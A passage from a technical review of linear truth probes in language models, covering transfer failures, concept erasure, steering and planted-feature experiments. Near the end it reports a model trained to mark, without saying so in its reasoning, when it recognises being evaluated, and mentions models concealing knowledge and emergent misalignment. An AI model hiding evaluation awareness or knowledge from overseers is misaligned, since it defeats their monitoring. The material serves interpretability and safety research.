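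Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. But a model may also know the fact and be unable to work out what a badly misspelled sentence says. They found a similar decline for questions the model had answered correctly on the benchmark, but a correct answer to the original question does not show that the model understood the altered one. When they asked the model directly whether the simple statements were true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. A useful control would be to ask the model to restore each altered statement to standard English, and to keep only those it restores correctly.

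Unusual style does not always lower a probe's score so much. Mishra and colleagues' clinical notes and casual rewrites had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, yet the textbook probes kept about two thirds of their above-chance score across the rewritten styles.

A target dataset can also provide less information for any method to recover. *How High Is 0.6?* demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On new data, the share of variation that a probe explained in one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the most that anyone could have explained from the same inputs fell from 0.82 to 0.47. To compare the two cases, the paper calculates

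(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score achievable from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the score achievable from all the inputs. The adjusted score was 0.78 on the original data and 0.82 on the new data, so the lower raw score did not mean that the model's representation had become worse. The ceiling is usually unknown for natural text, but a probe trained on the target data gives a lower estimate of it.

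### Information in another place or form

A probe may fail to transfer because the model represents truth at a position or layer the probe doesn't read. One way to check is to train new probes on the target data at other positions and layers, since a layer that works for simple facts may be too early for harder ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the common assumption that the last token contains the whole signal. It also reports that probes trained on last tokens give confident scores to words such as "the" and "city" that come before the statement has made any true or false claim. A confident score at a new position therefore doesn't show that the probe works there.

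*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Many did badly when trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, especially on long answers. Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still performed well, so the activations contained the information in each case but encoded it differently.

If a linear probe trained on the target fails, a non-linear one may succeed. In Mishra and colleagues' medical data, a small neural network improved the average AUROC by only 0.037, so a non-linear signal was not a major cause of failure. When a neural network does much better, researchers should train it on shuffled labels to check that it has not merely memorised the examples.

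Compressing the activations before training can also discard what a probe needs for transfer, even when the probe still works on its source dataset. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the leading k directions of the activations. On TriviaQA, the source dataset, even two directions gave a score significantly above chance. On a dataset of questions about more obscure subjects, transfer held up with 256 directions, disappeared with 16 and reversed with 4.

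### Changing one thing at a time

Most pairs of datasets differ in several ways, so a failure has many possible causes. To separate some of them, Mishra and colleagues measured other shifts besides style. AUROC fell by an average of 0.03 when the probe moved to new medical specialties, 0.12 on a second set of exam questions and 0.21 on questions from Indian entrance exams. They then rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the format of the source exam without changing the answers. The AUROC was 0.561 before rewriting and 0.559 after, so the format was not the problem. They suspect the cause is how the wrong answers in the Indian questions were written, but they reached this explanation by elimination and have not tested it directly.

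The table lists the main causes, with a sign and a control for each.

| Cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | High AUROC but poor accuracy | Refit the threshold and calculate AUROC within each format |
| Few or noisy source examples | Low cosine between probes from two halves of the source | Add source examples and use the split-half cosine as the benchmark |
| Different prompt or final token | The score changes when only the prompt or position does | Use the same prompt and choose the token by its role |
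| Wording that predicts the label | A classifier without the model gives a similar transfer score | Reword the target and exclude items that appear in the source |
| Model does not know the answer | The model answers wrongly, and probes trained on the target fail | Keep items it answers correctly in the target's own wording |
| Information elsewhere or non-linear | Another position, layer or kind of probe succeeds on the target | Train target probes across positions and layers, with shuffled labels as a check |

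Before treating a failure as evidence about a concept, a researcher should at least:

1. Train a probe of the same kind on the target data, at the same layer and position, and check that it succeeds.
2. Report AUROC without converting reversals into successes, and compare it with the scores from shuffled labels.
3. Check that two halves of the source data give similar directions.
4. Put a wording-only classifier through the same transfer.
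5. Match the prompt and the token position, then change the remaining differences one at a time.

Some of these problems are more likely than others to produce a reversal. Random noise and missing knowledge tend to move AUROC towards 0.5, and a shifted threshold leaves it unchanged. Surface wording can push AUROC far below 0.5, so the wording baseline is especially important for interpreting a reversal.

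## What joint training, erasure and intervention add

A transfer failure that persists under these controls is good evidence about what the probe detects, but it doesn't show how many truth directions the activations contain or whether the model uses any of them. Joint training can find a direction that works in several domains, but that direction may be a sum of separate ones. Concept erasure changes activations so that no linear probe can read a chosen property from them, which gives better evidence about how many directions there are. Researchers can test whether the model uses those directions by intervening on it as it runs.

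### Erasing a concept

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an erasure method called iterative null-space projection:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Project this direction out of every activation by replacing x with x′ = x − (w·x)w, so that every activation scores 0 on the probe.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed activations and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the more common class.

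One round of erasure is rarely enough, because activations often carry the same information in several places. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest case, an activation (y, y) whose entries both equal the label. If the first probe reads only the first entry, projecting out its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the label from the second entry without error.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on vectors for strongly male-associated and female-associated words. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the method had removed only the information that linear classifiers can use.

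Each round also destroys whatever else the activations encode along the removed direction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, reduced this damage. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Erasing a two-class concept therefore only requires removing the difference between two means. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the one direction along which the class means still differ, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

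x′ = x − δ · [v·(x − μ)] / (v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference in means, μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. Apart from its length, v is the linear discriminant direction. LEACE thus uses a discriminant probe to estimate how far an activation lies towards one class, then subtracts that much of the difference in means. An activation at either class mean moves to μ.

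The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about which layer relies most on a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the concept, and hurt prediction most at layer 6. LEACE, another erasure method, removed 17 dimensions and hurt prediction most at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore come more from removing hundreds of dimensions than from removing part-of-speech information.

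*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if two thirds of the positive examples score 1, the rest score −2, and every negative example scores 0, both classes have a mean of 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. Researchers should therefore still measure AUROC after applying LEACE.

### Directions for every kind of truth and for one

Ying and colleagues used iterative projection to collect truth directions in two stages. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all their domains together, stored its direction, projected it out and repeated. This gave five orthogonal directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the others also worked across domains.

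In the second stage, they removed these general directions, along with others shared by only some of the domains, then ran the same procedure on each domain separately. Most of the new directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The number of shared directions they removed is unclear, because the main text gives 14 and an appendix gives more than 20.

The domain-specific directions are the more informative result. Probes for each of the five kinds of truth had transferred well to the others, which gave no sign that each kind also had its own directions. The general directions are weaker evidence of a shared representation. Suppose city statements have the activation (t, t, 0, 0) and chat answers have (0, 0, t, t), where t is 1 for true and −1 for false. The two domains use different coordinates, but the direction (1, 0, 1, 0) separates true from false in both.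 After that direction is projected out, (0, 1, 0, 1) also separates them in both. All five general directions could likewise be sums of unrelated domain-specific directions.

Ying and colleagues then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time, trained new probes on the changed activations, and recomputed the transfer matrix. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data. However, these other probes now failed on some domains and still transferred well to others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased and which kind the probe was trained on.

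The erasure results rule out two simple accounts that a transfer matrix alone cannot rule out. If all five kinds of truth shared one direction and had no others, erasing one kind would have erased them all. If each kind had only its own direction, erasing one would have left transfer among the others unchanged. The observed pattern implies that some kinds share directions that others lack.

The result doesn't show how strong those partly shared directions are. Suppose the difference between true and false is (1, 0) for logical statements and (1, 0.1) for fictional ones, and the noise in the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.01. Erasing logical truth removes the first entry. A new probe can still classify fictional statements almost perfectly from the second entry, even though it was a tiny part of the original difference. That probe will fail on any domain where true and false statements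 don't differ in the second entry.

### Changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions affect what a model says. Their prompts contained two Spanish vocabulary statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to label. They measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement. For false statements, their measure of the effect is

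normalised indirect effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_false and D_true are the averages for false and true statements without steering, and D_steered is the average for false statements with it. If D_false is −0.4, D_true is 0.6 and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.37, the effect is 0.77. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and calculated the corresponding effect. The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

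| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City facts and negated city facts | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

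The direction from likely and unlikely text, in the last row, gave the most surprising result. As a probe, it had done worse than chance on several true-false datasets, yet intervening with it in LLaMA-2-13B closed 70% of the gap between false and true statements. A large causal effect is therefore not enough to establish which concept a direction represents.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may come from the close correlation between truth and text probability in the vocabulary statements, but they leave this open. The model might use probability as a clue to truth, or the likely-text direction might contain part of a truth direction. A researcher could separate these explanations by finding a truth direction on other data, projecting it out of the likely-text direction, and steering with the remainder.

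Vector length may also explain part of the advantage of difference in means in their comparison of fitting methods. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's representation gave the same score on that direction's probe as the average true statement. This makes the logistic-regression vector shorter than the difference-in-means vector whenever the two point in different directions.

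In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) controlled for the size of the push by comparing directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In three recent models, they tested a range of directions between a discriminant probe and the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. The size of the push therefore cannot fully explain why good probes can be poor steering vectors.

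#### General directions steered the wrong way

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the directions from their two-stage procedure. They tested on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much steering changed log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

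These effects were small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were smallest where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The domain-specific directions mostly raised the probability of answers that were already more likely.

The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with a factual test. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even further. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum in which only the domain-specific parts affect behaviour. Steering on both sycophantic and factual answers would be a fairer test of a direction meant to cover both.

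Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split outside truth research. For a given concept, the representations that were most stable across prompt formats were largely distinct from those that drove the model's performance. A probe direction that transfers well may therefore not be the one that controls the output.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether changing a direction is enough to change the model's behaviour. Researchers test necessity, or whether the behaviour depends on the information, by removing that information.

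In April 2026, an independent researcher tested directions for refusal and sycophancy by steering with them and by removing them. All of the directions could steer behaviour, but removing them often failed to reduce it. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The researcher suspected that the direction mostly tracked some other difference between the two classes, such as formality. After the researcher discarded the main direction of variation within the classes and recomputed the difference in means, removing the new direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. In Llama-3, removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction did not.

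Erasure can also have an effect where steering fails. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering did not correct a model's medical errors, but erasing the same kind of information with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The model may depend on that information even though shifting its activations by a fixed amount along one direction did not improve its answers.

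Jiang objects that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information, because the information usually survives elsewhere in the activation. He trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. On two of his three tasks, removing the probe's direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, but new probes could still read the information afterward, so the small drop doesn't show that the networks weren't using it.

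When Jiang kept removing directions, up to 100, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of less than 4%. Jiang therefore recommends fitting a new probe after every removal. If the new probe succeeds, a small effect from the removal doesn't show that the model doesn't need the concept, and a large effect shows only that the model depended on that direction.

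The logistic-regression direction for sycophancy in the April results may therefore have been one of several directions carrying the information, so its failure doesn't show that the model didn't use what the probe detected. Successful removals also need a control. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), removing one direction lowered a model's rate of emergent misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. This shows that the model depended on that direction in particular, although about half of the behaviour remained.

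*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) had already combined repeated erasure with random controls in BERT. A probe detected the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy to 62%, compared with 90% after erasing the same number of random directions. Across six linguistic properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on the property.

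#### Moving an activation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence about part of a model:

- **Necessity:** removing the part damages a behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from its activation.
- **Repair:** after the part has been removed, restoring its original activation in the same prompt undoes the damage.
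- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving its activation into a different prompt also moves the computation.

Quirke studied attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to control arithmetic with clock times. Removing the group of heads it belonged to damaged the answers, and the group's activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the head's activation at the prompt tokens undid 82% of the damage from removing it.

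He then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt and found that it carried general context rather than a specific instruction to add. The copied activation raised the log probability of the answer to the addition problem by 1.21, but a control activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.34.

None of the heads Quirke tested showed clean cross-prompt transfer, but this is limited evidence that no such heads exist. The full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. In a check of the method, a vector known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. A failed transfer may therefore mean that the prompt overrode the activation.

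### A sequence of tests for one probe

Return to the invented city-facts probe, with an AUROC of 0.99 on affirmed city statements and 0.05 on negated ones. Suppose that a probe trained on negated statements works at the same layer, and that wording alone doesn't explain the reversal. A researcher could then run four more tests:

1. **Joint training.** Train a new probe on equal numbers of affirmed and negated city statements, then test it on both kinds of statement about translations.
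2. **Erasing a rival.** Use LEACE to erase word association, and test the original city-facts probe again on negated statements. The data for fitting LEACE must include surprising truths, so that association varies independently of both truth and negation.
3. **Steering.** Add the original probe's direction while the model judges translations, and compare it with random directions that have the same effect on unrelated text.
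4. **Erasing from the running model.** Erase truth and association in separate runs while the model judges new statements. Check each time that a new probe cannot read the erased property, and compare the damage with random erasure.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | High on cities and translations | The layer linearly encodes only association and the presence of "not" |
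| | High on cities, near 0.5 on translations | This joint direction works for both topics |
| | Near 0.5 on cities | The layer has a constant, linearly readable truth direction for these statements |
| Erasing a rival | AUROC rises from 0.05 to well above 0.5 | The probe detects only association |
| | AUROC rises to about 0.5 | The probe also has a substantial constant truth component |
| | AUROC stays near 0.05 | Linearly encoded association causes the reversal |
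| Steering | Much larger effect than random directions | Later layers ignore the probe's direction |
| | No larger effect | This push is sufficient at this layer and strength |
| Erasing from the running model | Only erasing truth does more damage than random erasure | The model needs linearly readable association at this layer |
| | Only erasing association does | The model needs linearly readable truth at this layer |
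| | Both do | The model can judge the statements equally well without either one |
| | Neither does | The model needs either property in linear form at this layer |

Suppose the joint probe scores 0.97 on cities and 0.94 on translations. After the researcher erases association, the original probe's AUROC on negated statements rises from 0.05 to 0.85. Its direction has a steering effect of 0.60, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% when the researcher erases truth, but only to 93% when they erase association and 94% with random erasure.

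In that case, the original probe detects mostly association, with a weaker truth component that the reversal had hidden. The layer also encodes truth in a direction that works for both topics, and the model needs that information to judge the statements. The probe's truth component now explains the steering effect better than reliance on association, which the steering effect alone could have suggested. "True" and "commonly believed" still describe that component equally well, because erasing association doesn't separate them and the statements in the other tests are either both or neither.

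## Checking the inference where the features are known

In the invented case above, nobody could check whether the probe mostly detects association, because nobody knows in advance which features a real language model encodes. A fair check needs a system whose features are known. Researchers have come close to this by simulating the data, training models to make predictable mistakes, and building a model small enough that they could work out how it represents truth.

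### Random networks that pass the transfer test

The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues contains two hidden quantities, so the right answer is known exactly. They trained networks of the same shape as the random networks described earlier to report the two quantities. Once the networks were wide enough, a linear readout could not distinguish a network that had learned the quantities from one that had learned nothing.

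Their three diagnostics test for a linear world model, in which a linear function of the hidden quantities accounts for all but a small remainder of the activations:

- **Reverse predictivity** is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the hidden quantities can explain.
- **Spectral concentration** looks only at the leading directions of variation, one for each hidden quantity, and measures how much of the variation along them is linear in the quantities.
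- **Transfer** tests the readout under new conditions.

Suppose an activation has ten independent entries, each with variance 1. Two are the hidden quantities and the other eight are unrelated to them. A linear readout recovers both quantities perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 2/10. The wide random networks scored about 0.2. Trained networks with 1,024 units scored 0.99 when trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one.

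Transfer was the least informative of the three. It separated trained from random networks at small and moderate widths, but very wide random networks did almost as well as trained ones. It also didn't distinguish networks trained with the penalty from those trained without it. A readout that works under new conditions is therefore only weak evidence that a network has learned the quantity. A failure is also weak evidence that the quantity is missing, because in narrower random networks a readout could work well within its training range and worse outside it.

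Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on all three measures as necessary for a linear world model but not sufficient. The wide random networks show why high transfer is not enough. Spectral concentration can also be high when the leading directions hold only a small part of the total variance. This caution seems less necessary for reverse predictivity. With a score of R, the remainder has (1 − R)/R times the variance of the linear part, so a score near 1 almost meets the definition of a linear world model, at least on the data tested.

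A low reverse predictivity doesn't rule out much either. A language model could encode truth perfectly along one direction and still score near zero for truth, because its activations encode thousands of other things.

Kutluozen and colleagues also built an image benchmark, SVG-World, which draws the same layouts of people and animals in two visual styles. They trained readouts of the figures' positions on one style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the pretrained vision model DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the same network with random weights. Pretraining helped about as much across styles as within them. However, the predictions had the wrong scale in the new style, and without rescaling they were far worse than always guessing the average position. This resembles a probe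 whose threshold no longer fits.

The fitting method can return the wrong direction even for a known, readable feature. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that, in a toy transformer, probes fitted without a penalty on large weights decoded their target but failed when used to intervene on the network. When the penalty was chosen by how well the interventions worked, the probes mostly passed the intervention test.

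### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing the inference in language models. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For sums, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. For reviews, Bob says "positive" if the text contains any of 2,000 positive words.

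Mallen and colleagues tested the argument from transfer with two candidate concepts, one of which was a rival they planted themselves. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since these are the same for Alice but differ on Bob's prompts. They scored the probes on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC near 1 indicates that the probe detects the correct answer, and an AUROC near 0 indicates that it detects the model's output.

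At suitable layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the model's output on Alice's prompts either. Mallen and colleagues adjusted each AUROC for a floor and a ceiling, as *How High Is 0.6?* does, to show how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe each method recovered. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

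| Probe | Gap recovered, Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on answer pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method | 54% |
| The same method, fitted on all the questions | 15% |

"Answer pairs" means the probe received two activations for each question, one after each possible answer. The unsupervised method rarely followed Bob's answers when fitted on Alice's easy questions, although it had picked up a character's opinion in other experiments. Fitting it on Bob's questions as well removed most of this benefit.

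The choice of layer could change the conclusion. Probes from the middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes predicted the model's output. But Mallen and colleagues also trained a final-layer probe on correct answers to Bob's prompts, and it scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The final layer therefore encoded the correct answer, even if a probe trained on Alice's prompts did not recover it.

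Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its source data as it does at the best layer. Applying this rule requires only source data, but they proposed it after seeing which layers transferred well, so the reported scores may be a little too high.

The experiment also shows how planting a feature can go wrong. On the questions about capital cities and authors, the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes. For capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so the recovered share of that gap meant little. Even where the training worked, it determined only what the models said, and the researchers still had to infer how the models encoded the answers. The design also cannot separate "the correct answer" from "what Alice would say", because Alice is always right. Quirky models are still used, for instance in *MechELK* (2026), which tests a method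 for finding knowledge that a model's answers conceal.

### A truth direction with a known origin

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a model in which they could follow a truth direction from its origin. Each training text consists of two facts, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With a fixed probability ρ, both facts are correct, and otherwise both attributes are random. A model that can tell whether the first fact is true therefore knows how confident to be about the second. This saves at most

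H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 at ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, a one-layer model learned to make the distinction. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and a linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The direction arises in two steps. First, attention adds together a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. After training, these partly cancel when the attribute is the one stored for that subject, which makes the activation shorter for true facts. Second, the network divides each activation by its length. Suppose the contributions cancel completely for a true fact and leave a remainder of length 2 for a false one, and that a separate entry always equals 1. After the division, that entry is still 1 for a true fact but 1/√5, or about 0.45, for a false one, so a linear probe can separate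 the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, no linear probe can do this at the first attribute without the division.

"True" here means only that the attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in training. Truth and word association are therefore the same thing in this model, so a transfer test could not separate them. The mechanism also does not process the word "not". If a larger model used this mechanism without correction, a probe reading its output should give reversed answers on negated statements, much like the probes from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this.

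The small model also gives a clear example of a probe reading the wrong position. With 512 subjects, Ravfogel and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.57 at the first attribute and 0.91 one token later, where the model needs the information to predict the second attribute.

They did not test transfer between kinds of fact. In their natural-language experiments, they trained each model on a single relation, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to later research. Their account suggests training one model on texts in which facts about birthplaces and languages are always true or false together, and another on texts in which the two vary independently. If models share a truth direction because it helps them predict other facts, probes should transfer better in the first model. But if they share it because of the cancellation, probes might transfer equally well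 in both, since a match shortens the activation whatever the relation.

### A misread failure in a board-game model

In one case, after a probe failed, researchers worked out which feature the model encoded. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that non-linear probes could read the colour of each square from the model's activations but linear probes could not, and they concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

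*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. The best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so the signal for black cancels out when the training data include both. A probe for black trained only on odd moves should succeed on odd moves and make reversed predictions on even ones, with an abstraction score of −1.

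Nanda and colleagues then added the new directions to the model's activations to change who owned a disc. Errors in the predicted legal moves fell from an average of 2.72 per position without the intervention to 0.10 with it, so the model uses these directions. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a classifier given who placed each disc, but not the captures, is only 81% accurate on the new labels, so wording doesn't explain the result either.

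The first conclusion from the failure was therefore wrong, and trying a better candidate led to the right one. But Nanda and colleagues knew the game's rules, so they had few plausible candidates to consider. They also found their answer by relabelling the data, without a matrix of transfer scores.

### Planted features and the missing blind test

In a stricter, blind check, one team would plant a feature in a model and another would try to identify it from a probe's successes and failures alone. No published study appears to have done this.

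*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised that someone was evaluating it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then built ten linear probes on the original model, which had never learned the symbol's meaning, but none of the probes reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations.

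The probes did not use the planted label, but the analysts were not trying to infer a concept. It is also uncertain which concept the training planted. The table shows how often the model produced the symbol on five datasets, all but the last of which are evaluations.

| Dataset | No hint | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
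| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

Without a hint, the symbol seems to mean something closer to "this looks like a test question" than "this is an evaluation". A perfect probe for evaluations would flag HarmBench and be marked wrong for it. This cannot fully explain the failures, because some of the ten probes came from examples where the original model had said that a prompt looked like a test question.

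Other studies with planted features address different questions. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and their methods recovered the word. But the secret is the same in every conversation, so the experiment can't test transfer. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses truth probes to measure beliefs the researchers had implanted in a model. It checks that the probes transfer to a topic left out of training, then assumes they detect belief.

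A blind test could be small. One team could train 20 small models on artificial text in which truth, word association, common belief and text probability vary separately, and plant one concept in each model. The other team would see only the transfer scores and choose which concept each model contains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a feature can match "honesty" in one set of contrasting examples and a different label in another, so some models should contain a concept that is not on the list, with "none of these" as a fifth answer. Random guessing would give four right answers on average, and nine or more only about 1% of the time.

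The results would also replace guesses, such as the chances of a reversal used in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, with measurements.

The hardest part would be confirming which concept the model actually learned. The model barely learned Bob's mistakes about capitals, and it may have learned a different meaning for the § symbol than the designers intended. If the planted concept differs from the one the model learned, analysts could identify the feature correctly and still be marked wrong. The first team would have to confirm each feature independently, by intervening on the model or by working through its weights. This is easiest in very small networks, which are also the least like the language models people want to probe.
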